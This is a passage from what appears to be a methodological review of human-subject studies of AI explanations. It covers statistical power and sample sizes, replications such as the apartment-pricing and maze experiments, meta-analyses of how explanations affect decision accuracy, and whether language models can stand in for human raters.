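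A large sample isn't enough to justify conclusions about people unlike the participants. Even if a study of two thousand American crowdworkers shows that highlights have a small effect on them, it doesn't show how doctors in Malaysia would respond. Of the 152 studies that Peters and Carman classified as testing only laypeople, 107 gave no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background, so some of the "laypeople" may have been programmers.

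More recent reviews have not repeated the count of power analyses, but they report how many people took part. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* covers 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants each. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 studies. For comparison, *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 analysis by Caine of studies at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. The last column shows the smallest effect that a study of typical size could detect 80% of the time with its participants split into two equal groups.

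| Studies | Typical number of participants | Smallest effect detected reliably (SMD) |
|---|---|---|
| CHI, 2016 analysis | 20 (median) | 1.25 |
| Explanations in healthcare | 34.5 (mean) | 0.95 |
| Explanations in interactive systems | 95 (mean) | 0.57 |

The last row probably makes the studies look better than they are, because a few very large studies raise the mean and many studies have more than two groups. Even so, the effect in that row is more than six times the pooled effect of 0.09.

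Studies with medical experts are even smaller. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 papers from 2018 to 2023. Most involved ten or fewer medical professionals, and 29 reported no statistical test. Of the 21 papers that reported a positive effect of explanations, 15 had not tested it statistically.

Most of these studies showed every condition to every participant, which does reduce the number of people needed. If a person's scores in two conditions correlate at r, then:

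total number of people = 2 × (1 − r) × (2.80 ÷ d)²

Testing each person in both conditions reduces the number of people needed. If the correlation between a person's two scores (r) and the standardized effect size (d) are both 0.5, a study needs 32 people in total instead of 126 split between two groups. But a study of ten doctors would still reliably detect only an effect of about 0.9 or larger, and what the doctors learn in one condition may affect how they do in the next.

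A large sample cannot make up for a missing comparison. In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies of explanations and found that most lacked important features such as a baseline or placebo explanations.

### Does a power analysis settle the matter?

A power analysis is only as reliable as the effect size that researchers assume, and they often choose this by convention. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who popularised power analysis, called an SMD of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers comparing several groups can use a similar measure, f, for which 0.25 is medium. For example, *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested a tool that corrects misreadings of AI explanations, assumed a medium effect. It calculated that it needed 53 people per condition and recruited 320 in total.

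That plan is careful by the standards of this field, and a tool that corrects specific mistakes may well have a medium effect, but nothing about the tool justifies 0.25 specifically. If the true effect were as small as the pooled effect of explanations on decisions, comparing two of the study's conditions would detect it about 7% of the time.

The conventional labels for effect sizes also cause confusion. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes both d = 0.25 and f = 0.25 as medium, although a medium d is 0.5. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) planned for a small effect and analysed data from 628 people in five conditions. If the groups were about equal, the smallest SMD that a comparison of any two would reliably detect is about 0.35, which is closer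 to medium than small.

The expected effect size can come from a pilot study instead of a convention, but pilots are usually too small to estimate it well. If a pilot with 20 people per group finds an SMD of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1. At the upper end, the main study would need 13 people per group, and at the lower end the explanation does harm. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* used its pilot to estimate how much people varied but replaced the pilot's effects with values considered plausible. This avoids relying on a noisy estimate, but the values are still guesses.

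It is better to base the sample size on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose the review site sorts 100,000 reviews a year, and highlights would help its editors judge 1,000 more of them correctly, a gain of one percentage point. That gain might justify highlights that take no extra time to read, but not highlights that add ten seconds to every review, or nearly 280 hours of work a year. The site's managers can decide what gain would be worthwhile without knowing the true effect. If they would need 4,000 participants to detect a one-point gain, they at least know that a study of 100 people is too small.

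*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) comes close to this by stating its limits in percentage points. With 50 people in each of four groups, it had 80% power to detect a difference in accuracy of 8.6 points. That figure is for a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. For a two-tailed test, it would be about 9.7 points. The study's plan also included tests of whether one group was worse than another by less than ten points. Unlike a non-significant result from an ordinary test, such a test can provide evidence that a difference is small.

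A power analysis justifies a sample size better than a comparison with earlier studies does, because a sample can be five times the usual size and still be too small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* reports a power analysis and also notes that its 100 participants exceed the usual numbers at CHI.

### When is a small study enough?

Researchers sometimes can't recruit enough people for a useful comparison. In the review of healthcare studies, 21 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of them listed the sample size as a limitation. When users are hard to find, the review recommends a thorough qualitative study instead, because hypothesis tests on a handful of people provide little evidence.

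Interviews with a few people can still show how someone might misread an explanation. If 30% of editors would think that a highlighted word must be positive, the chance that at least one of five editors makes this mistake is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The designers can then fix the problem without knowing exactly how common it is. But five editors have only a 23% chance of revealing a mistake that 5% of editors make, so a small study in which nobody is confused does not show that the explanation is clear.

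Qualitative researchers can justify their sample size by saturation, the point at which further interviews produce no new ideas. None of the 27 qualitative studies in Peters and Carman's review justified its sample size, by saturation or otherwise.

*It makes you think* (2025) is a small study that reports its numbers honestly. With 12 participants per condition, it tested whether short provocations encourage critical thinking in people who work with AI. The researchers observed effects of 0.45 to 0.49 on their questionnaires, but calculated that they could reliably detect only effects of 1.2 or more and said the study was underpowered.

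*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) had even less data. The researchers recruited ten people to compare a chatbot that explains a medical classifier with an ordinary dashboard. They excluded five because their questionnaires showed signs of AI-written answers or other bad-faith participation, which left five questionnaires and three interviews. They ran no significance tests and presented the numbers as descriptive. The interviews can still suggest changes to the chatbot, but five questionnaires are too few to show which system explains the classifier better.

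## Do the reported effects of explanations replicate?

Five questionnaires can't show which of two systems explains a classifier better, but later studies might. Researchers can follow up a first result in several ways, which answer different questions. For a finding that highlights help people predict the film-review classifier, they could do the following:

| Follow-up | What researchers do | What agreement with the first result shows |
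|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Recalculate the result from the original answers | The first analysis was sound |
| Direct replication | Show the same reviews and highlights to new people | The result was not an accident of who took part |
| Conceptual replication | Test highlights on restaurant reviews, or with a different task | The effect is not limited to one set of materials |
| Meta-analysis | Average the effects from many studies | How large the effect is on average, and how much it varies |

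A failed direct replication casts doubt on the original result. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, because either the original result was due to chance or the change in materials affected the outcome. A meta-analysis gives the most precise estimate, but averaging doesn't remove a flaw shared by many of the studies.

Comparing p-values is a poor way to judge whether a result has replicated, and it is better to compare the two effect sizes and their intervals. If the true effect is an SMD of 0.2 and two identical studies each have 63 people per group, there is a 32% chance that one finds a significant effect and the other doesn't, purely because of sampling error.

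### Have other teams repeated these studies?

Independent teams have very rarely replicated explanation studies directly. The clearest example is a replication of *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*. In the original study, three people ranked written justifications for verdicts on factual claims. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had three new raters, all doctoral students with experience of fact-checking or similar tasks, rank the same justifications for 40 of the claims. The new raters judged only coverage, meaning whether a justification includes the important points.

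Each claim had three justifications. Human fact-checkers had written one, and two AI models had produced the others. One model had learned to explain verdicts and to reach them at the same time, and the other had learned to explain separately. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

| | Original raters, as published | Original raters, same 40 claims | New raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human justification | 1.48 | 1.47 | 1.58 |
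| Model with joint training | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| Model with separate training | 1.89 | 1.88 | 2.03 |
| Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The order is the same and the gaps are similar. Joint training beat separate training by 0.19 ranks the first time and 0.20 the second. All the new ranks are higher, probably because the new raters gave fewer ties. One new rater preferred the jointly trained model to the human justifications, which none of the original three had done.

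The average ranks that the two panels gave to individual justifications correlated at 0.54. The replication went about as well as the noise in the ratings allowed. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages from three raters who agree this little would have reliabilities of roughly 0.53 and 0.62, so two panels judging exactly the same quality should correlate at about 0.57.

This success is limited, though, because both panels saw the same justifications and the result could differ for other claims. Loakman and Lin also repeated the ratings for only one of the four criteria, and the original raters had agreed much less on two of the others.

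In a second example, Grimmelikhuijsen found that explaining an algorithm's decisions makes them seem more trustworthy to the public. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the experiment in China and again found that explanations raised trust. They also found that accessibility (roughly, whether outsiders can inspect the algorithm) mattered, which the original study did not find. Culture, translation or chance could explain this difference. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists Fang, Zhou and Chen's as the only replication of the study and records its outcome as mixed.

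### Four experiments on apartment prices

More often, researchers repeat their own work. In the most thorough case, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments on apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in total (1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800). They excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and were then tested on 12 new ones. For each test apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Ten of the test apartments were ordinary. The other two, always shown last, had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. The more extreme one, which the team had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

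Two results were stable across experiments. People predicted the output of the visible two-feature model best in both experiments that tested this. In the three experiments that compared that model with the hidden eight-feature model, people never followed it significantly more closely. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed either model more closely. In the third experiment, the team also measured the weight of advice and again found no significant difference between the two models.

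Repeating a null result makes it more informative. No single comparison here can rule out an SMD of about 0.2 in either direction. Pooling the three comparisons, which included 1,205 people, gives an estimate close to zero with a margin of error of about 0.11. A moderate effect is therefore very unlikely, but the pooled data can't rule out one as small as 0.09, the average effect of explanations on decisions.

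The third main result, that visible models made large mistakes harder to correct, did not appear every time. The table shows how much less people moved away from the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment when they could see the model's coefficients. The SMDs are approximations calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | What was different | Harm from a visible model (SMD) | 95% interval |
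|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| 2 | Prices at typical US levels | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| 3 | People estimated all the prices before they saw the model | 0.01 | −0.13 to 0.15 |
| 4 | No guessing of the model's prediction | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.56 |
| 4, with a warning | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

In the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted a difference between the groups but not its direction. In the second, they correctly predicted that visible models would do harm. This is much stronger evidence than the first experiment alone, because they predicted the surprising result before they collected new data.

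The third experiment's interval excludes the estimates from the other experiments, so more noise alone does not explain its result. The result differs clearly from the second experiment's, but its difference from the first is borderline. Something about the procedure probably removed the effect.

The team suggests two reasons. Seeing the coefficients may overload people with information and make them overlook the strange layout. People may also have been influenced by a number they had just given. In the first two experiments, that number was their guess at the model's prediction. People who could see the coefficients guessed accurately, so they started from a price that was too high. In the third experiment, the number was their own estimate of the price.

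The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, but the harm remained, so guessing can't fully explain it. A red message about the unusual combination of rooms appeared to remove the harm, as the overload theory predicts. The evidence from a second, even smaller unusual apartment is weaker. The harm there was 0.35 without the message and 0.16 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

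The third experiment suggests that asking people for their own estimates first might be enough to prevent the harm from showing them a model's coefficients. Designers may therefore not need to hide the coefficients, even though the first experiment alone might suggest they should. It is still not certain that this change made the difference, because participants also practised on three apartments instead of ten, did not see the model during practice and saw every test apartment twice.

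In a pilot for the third experiment, the procedure affected the measure. People estimated each apartment's price just before they saw the model's prediction for it. Those who could see the two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, presumably because they had learned its coefficients from earlier apartments. The weight of advice depends on the first estimate, so the groups would not have been comparable. The team changed the procedure to collect all the first estimates before introducing the model.

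One effect shrank between experiments. In the first, people said they were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one (SMD 0.23). In the nearly identical second experiment, the difference was 0.07 and no longer significant. The team had not preregistered a hypothesis about confidence, and an unplanned finding is more likely to be an overestimate. But the drop from 0.23 to 0.07 is small enough to be due to chance, so the second experiment doesn't show that the first finding was false.

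All four experiments came from one team, which used workers on the same platform and apartments in the same neighbourhood. Every experiment used the same invented apartment to test how people handled the model's mistakes. For a milder case, an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with visible and hidden models did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction, although those with visible models estimated the price less accurately in the first two experiments. The experiments are good evidence that the results replicate with different people, but weak evidence that they replicate with different apartments. A replication by an independent team using different properties, or a task other than pricing, would add more than a fifth experiment of the same kind.

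### Does a harder task make explanations more useful?

Many studies have found that explanations don't stop overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't improve their performance further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

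*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed this experiment and also found no significant improvement from explanations. The reanalysis used the same participants' answers, so it confirms the calculation but does not replicate the experiment.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such results come from a narrow range of tasks. In some of them, checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task alone. For example, a person answering a question about a passage has to read the passage, and a written explanation adds to the reading. People may then accept the AI's answer to save effort. Checking would be worthwhile if the task were much harder and the explanation still easy to check.

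They tested this with mazes, in which participants had to choose the correct exit out of four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the mistake.

The table shows how much the highlighted route reduced overreliance. The figures appear to be differences in log-odds, so 0 means no effect and 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times as high without the route.

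| Maze | People | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | 170 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | the same 170 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard (50 × 50) | another 170 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Hard, with bonuses for correct answers | 114 new people | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

The last row is a replication by the same team with new participants, and it supports the finding that highlighted routes help in hard mazes. The evidence that difficulty *causes* the benefit is weaker, because the interval for easy mazes is so wide that it includes the estimate for hard ones. Comparing the two effects directly would give a difference of about 1.6, with an interval that includes zero. Vasconcelos and colleagues count the result for easy mazes as support for their prediction that explanations make no difference there, but it is better described as inconclusive.

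The evidence is stronger on the effort needed to check an explanation. In both medium and hard mazes, people accepted more of the AI's mistakes when it described its route in words ("left, up, right, up") than when it highlighted the route. The written routes did no better than no explanation. However, the highlighted-route group came from the first study, so this comparison reuses old data and is not a second test of highlights.

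A third study tried to make mistakes obvious by colouring the route blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group had only 15 people.

The maze results also suggest why an effect might not carry over to the film-review classifier. A highlighted route contains everything a person needs to check the answer, but an editor shown five highlighted words would still have to read the review to tell whether it is positive. A replication with text might fail because highlights are less helpful for checking the answer, even if the maze result is correct.

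*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier experiments on text, and its results fit this account. The tasks differed greatly in how much explanations could add to what people could do without them. All three types of explanation tested reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. Explanations can add less when people judge whether a text is positive or negative, since most readers can do that themselves.

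### Do long studies make people careless?

The length of a study might also affect its result. Participants often make 20 to 50 decisions in one sitting, and they may stop checking the AI's advice as they get tired. An editor who consults a classifier a few times a day might behave differently.

In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation with an AI's help. Some did all 50 in one session, and others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. Some in each group saw highlighted words as explanations. Every set of five biographies included one wrong AI prediction, so the team could track overreliance as the study went on.

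People generally accepted more wrong predictions and spent less time on each biography as the study progressed. Zhang and colleagues' regression implies that overreliance rose by about 13 percentage points from the first set to the last. A study that stopped after 20 decisions might therefore report less overreliance than one with 50.

But shorter sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance. When the team compared each participant's overall overreliance, neither the session format (p = 0.21) nor the explanations (p = 0.48) made a significant difference. A second analysis found more overreliance with short sessions, the opposite of what the team had expected. Its small p-values are unreliable because it treated each group's ten averages, one per set of biographies, as independent, although they all came from the same people.

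The experiment had only 47 participants in four groups, so it could have missed even a large effect of session format. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the short format may have been no less tiring. Zhang and colleagues rightly leave open whether long studies cause overreliance or whether people come to trust an AI over time.

### What is the average effect across studies?

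If results depend on the task and the procedure, a few replications can't show how much explanations usually help. Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles that measured how often people were right when choosing between options, such as approving or rejecting a loan. Most of the studies had several groups, which gave 68 comparisons between AI advice with explanations and AI advice alone.

Precise studies count for more in the average. In the type of meta-analysis that Haag used, called a random-effects model, the weight of each comparison is roughly:

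weight = 1 ÷ (variance due to sampling + variance of the true effect between studies)

The second term allows the true effect to differ between studies, which is realistic when one study uses loans and another uses mazes. These are the main results:

| Explanations with AI advice, compared with | Participants | Pooled SMD | 95% interval | Variation not due to sampling (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
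| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

In the earlier example, an SMD of 0.09 was a gain of only 1.4 points in accuracy, whereas 0.52 would be about eight. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reached the same conclusion in one experiment on two datasets. AI predictions generally made people more accurate, but the evidence that explanations helped further was inconclusive. Without the condition that showed people predictions but no explanations, the researchers could easily have credited the whole gain to explanations.

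The effects also vary a lot around the average of 0.09. A rough calculation from Haag's figures suggests that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between about −0.35 and 0.5, from a noticeable loss of accuracy to a gain as large as that of advice with explanations over no support. Much of the variation comes from five unusual comparisons. Without them, the average is 0.10 and the range is roughly −0.1 to 0.3, which still includes small harmful effects.

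The type of explanation doesn't seem to account for the variation. The average was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These averages did not differ significantly (p = 0.49).

### Do weaker studies report larger effects?

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common concerns were that studies described random assignment poorly or excluded participants after assigning them to groups.

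| Risk of bias | Effect compared with no support | Effect compared with AI advice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| High | no such studies | 0.28 |

In the last column, the effect grows with the risk of bias, and the differences are significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15) and is no longer clearly different from zero. Haag concludes that the true benefit of explanations is probably even smaller than 0.09.

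That is a reasonable reading, but only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, and they may have differed in other ways, such as having more helpful explanations. In the comparison with no support, the low-risk studies had larger effects, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.31). If poor methods inflated results in general, we might expect the high-risk studies to have larger effects in this comparison too.

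Haag rated a study as low-risk if its only problem was a missing protocol, because preregistration is uncommon in many of these fields. Researchers in some low-risk studies may therefore not have planned their analysis in advance, and could have reported whichever analysis looked best.

Published studies may also be unrepresentative if researchers leave disappointing results in a drawer. When this happens, small published studies tend to have larger effects than big ones. Egger's test looks for this pattern by fitting:

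reported effect = underlying effect + b × standard error

If b is clearly above zero, less precise studies report larger effects. Haag found no sign of this in either comparison. For the comparison of explanations with AI advice alone, b was 0.27, with an interval from −0.54 to 1.07.

This is reassuring but far from conclusive, because the test can't rule out a bias large enough to produce the whole average effect of 0.09. For a study with a standard error of 0.2, a b of 0.27 would inflate the effect by 0.05, and a b of 1.07 would inflate it by 0.21. On the other hand, papers reporting that explanations fail to help have attracted a lot of attention in this field, so researchers may have less reason to hide such results than they do in other fields.

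An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Haag summarises, covered nine articles. It also found a benefit compared with no support and a small, non-significant one compared with AI advice alone. The two meta-analyses do not independently confirm each other, because they share some articles and Haag took missing statistics from the earlier one.

Haag's average applies only to accuracy on classification tasks when people can see the explanation. Haag excluded simulation tests and studies in which people saw explanations first and decided without them later, so explanations might still help people learn. The average also doesn't measure trust. Pooling trust ratings would be harder, because a meta-analysis is only meaningful if the studies measured the same thing, and studies of explanations define trust inconsistently and imprecisely. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of human-robot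 interaction research, describes a meta-analysis of 20 studies on children's trust in robots that found the same problem.

### What do replications in nearby fields suggest?

Few explanation studies have been independently replicated, but results from similar research can give a rough idea of what to expect. A large psychology project tried to replicate 100 published effects and succeeded with only 39.

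Robot research has few replications, but *Crisis Ahead?* describes one in which a team doubted the results of its own 42-participant experiment and ran it again with 200 people. The team also ran a version with a different robot and 140 people, and an online version with 396. Most of the original results did not appear in any of these three studies, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive. Another project repeated an experiment in Germany, the United States and Mexico. It confirmed one hypothesis but couldn't test a second at all three sites because two had lost data.

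Like many explanation studies, robot studies are small. In the meta-analyses that *Crisis Ahead?* covers, the median study had between 21 and 37 participants. But the first team chose to repeat a study because it already looked doubtful, so the failed replication is weak evidence of how often a typical result would replicate. Explanation studies should also be easier to replicate exactly, even if their effects are just as fragile. Robots vary, cost a lot and are hard to obtain, whereas another team can show the same highlights on a screen to hundreds of people within days.

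One well-known study found that people prefer scientific explanations that contain irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as a mention of the brain in an explanation of behaviour. If this effect is real, irrelevant detail might make AI explanations appealing too. But FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* records a failed replication (p = 0.376). The replication also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (p = 0.062), although that difference was very strong in the original study. This suggests the replication may have been too insensitive to detect the effect, so it is weak evidence against it.

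The closest comparison is with studies in which people judge AI-written text. *ReproHum*, the project behind Loakman and Lin's work, had different laboratories repeat such studies. An early report from the project, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (2023), found "worryingly low" reproducibility in both the scores and the conclusions drawn from them. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce a comparison of how fluent different models' texts were. They had limited information about the original study and no access to its participants' individual answers, so they couldn't tell whether the different result came from the participants or the procedure.

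These results are a reason for caution about studies in which a few people rate or rank written explanations, because the task is almost the same. They are less relevant to simulation tests and decisions, where each answer is right or wrong and raters' tastes matter less. Loakman and Lin's successful replication also shows that results can replicate despite low agreement between raters if the differences between the explanations are large enough.

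The same researchers now run these repeats regularly. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) describes the fourth round, and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth. The organisers of *ReproHum* obtain the materials from the original researchers, select one experiment and criterion, and give the repeating team standard instructions. Loakman and Lin needed only three raters for a little over an hour each. Repeating a simulation test would take far more people, but the organisers could select and document it in the same way.

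## Can language models stand in for human participants?

A study comparing 18 versions of an explanation, with 63 people per version, would need 1,134 participants and would still detect only medium-sized or larger differences. Few researchers can recruit that many people, so some use language models instead. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) collected almost nine million ratings from 14 language models on 17,802 explanations of film recommendations. Their 216 human participants rated only 100 of those explanations.

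Researchers use three kinds of substitute, and each measures something different:

| Substitute | What it does in the film-review study | What its score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | An algorithm learns from labelled examples to predict the classifier's output from a review and its highlights | Whether the highlights contain useful information |
| Model predictor | A language model reads an explanation and predicts the label of a new or edited review | Whether a reader with that model's abilities could use the information |
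| Simulated respondent | A language model rates "I trust this classifier" as if it were a participant | How people might answer, if the model imitates them well |

### Training an algorithm on explanations

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a separate agent, which they call a SimEval, for each explanation method. They train each agent on many examples that pair what a participant would see, such as a personal record and its explanation, with the correct answer to the participant's question. They then measure the agent's accuracy on new examples.

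They tested three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether the output would rise if one feature rose, and detecting whether someone had filled gaps in the training data with the average value. For the first task, they compared the agents with Hase and Bansal's participants. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 crowdworkers, 20 per condition. SHAP is a method that scores each feature's contribution to an output, and a GAM is a simple model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

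| Task | What the agent or person saw | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Detect the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
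| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

In the two tasks with new participants, where the agents' results differed widely between explanations, people's results also differed significantly. Small differences between the agents' results were much less informative. When the agents predicted the effect of a change after 1,000 training examples, they did second best with SHAP and worst with no explanation, the reverse of the order among people. After 16 examples, the agents' order matched people's. Chen, Johnson and colleagues rightly warn against relying on small differences.

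The result for the first task is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agent saw the explanation of the same record whose output it had to predict. LIME's weights approximate that output, so the agent could learn to predict it by adding them up. Hase and Bansal's participants did not see these explanations during their forward test. The human figures also match Hase and Bansal's combined results from the forward and counterfactual tests on the income records, so the agents and the people did not take the same test.

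Agents also can't show whether people will misread an explanation. People using SHAP were right about the effect of a change 41% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A positive SHAP score doesn't mean that raising the feature will raise the output, but a reader could easily assume so. An agent trained on the correct answers can learn to ignore the score.

### Language models that take the simulation test

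A language model can take a simulation test without special training. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), people and models read an explanation of one answer and judged what it implied about the answer to a related question. On factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with a person almost as well as two people agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.49 against 0.50). When predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with each other (0.30 against 0.27). The older GPT-3 did much worse on both tasks.

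GPT-4 was therefore about as useful as one more human rater. It can't replace a panel, because different people's errors partly cancel out, while asking GPT-4 again doesn't remove a mistake it makes every time. The task was also narrower than an ordinary simulation test, since people judged what an explanation logically implied and the researchers excluded questions about which it implied nothing.

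Models were a poor substitute for people who were free to predict however they liked. Hong and Roth's human participants gained only two percentage points from GPT-4's explanations. When two language models were given similar questions, the weaker one gained about 31 points and the stronger one about 15, averaged over explanations from three models. On the questions that people had also answered, a model's yes-or-no prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

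The gains are not strictly comparable, because the models could decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model scored 40.5% on one type of yes-or-no question. This is below chance, which suggests that declined questions counted as errors. If so, explanations could raise its score just by leading it to guess more often.

The largest recent test used only models as predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict the answers of 18 models, including some of the five themselves, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. They measured the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieved:

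normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model being explained. The same formula gives about 5% for Hong and Roth's human participants, although the questions and the explained models differed.

As a control, Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. Predictors still achieved 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. The remaining gain was statistically significant for all five model families, which is some evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. But a predictor that already has a lot of information about how language models answer medical questions may benefit more from such explanations than a patient would.

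### Do models and people give the same ratings?

Simulating people's ratings is even harder, because a rating has no correct answer to check against. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat a study of whether people found two types of explanation helpful. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but the results depended on the model and on whether it had access to its earlier answers.

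Other comparisons have been less encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which tested explanations from compressed language models, found no significant correlation between people's ratings and those of three models. The highest correlation was 0.50 (p = 0.10), which implies only 12 data points and a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. On trustworthiness, two of the models agreed closely with each other (0.86) but not with the third.

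Researchers can use agreement between human raters to decide which ratings to automate. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) studies explanations of circuits, groups of components inside a model that perform a task together. Two people agreed well on the quality of the descriptions (kappa 0.80) but less well on whether the plans for validating them were sound (0.46). The researchers left the second rating out of their official automated score, partly because of this lower agreement.

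A high correlation can hide disagreement about which explanation is best. These are the average ratings, out of five, that Wardatzky and colleagues collected for explanations written from five different prompts:

| What the prompt contained | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A description of a lay user and the goal of transparency | **3.63** | 3.55 |
| The same, plus the user's viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
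| A description of a lay user and the viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Only the viewing history | 3.49 | **3.58** |
| Only the recommender's own data | 3.12 | 2.61 |

Across the five rows, people's and models' average ratings correlate at 0.96, but the correlation falls to 0.19 without the last row, which both groups rated lowest. The explanation the models rated highest ranks fourth among people. People's top four averages are so close that their order could be partly chance, but a designer would have to choose between those four explanations.

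An explanation isn't necessarily good just because language models and people both rate it highly. The explanations people liked most came from a prompt that contained nothing about the user's tastes, so the language model that wrote them invented some tastes. The models standing in for participants gave these explanations their second-highest rating.

People and models may also have interpreted one of the questions differently. People who liked an explanation tended to agree that it would help them spot bad recommendations, but the models' answers to that question were almost unrelated to their other ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, cites evidence that models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. Such a difference in interpretation is the same problem as a lack of measurement invariance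 between countries.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between GPT-5.4's ratings and those of 48 people, but the people rated only six explanations of a single case. GPT-5.4 also rated how closely explanations reflected a model's real reasoning. Those ratings hardly correlated (−0.13) with a test that removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. A rater that sees only the explanation has little basis for judging whether it reflects the model's reasoning.

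### What does a rank correlation of 0.65 mean?

The broadest comparison is *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), which adapted five human studies for 14 language models. The average rank correlation between models and people was 0.65, and every model's overall average correlation was positive.

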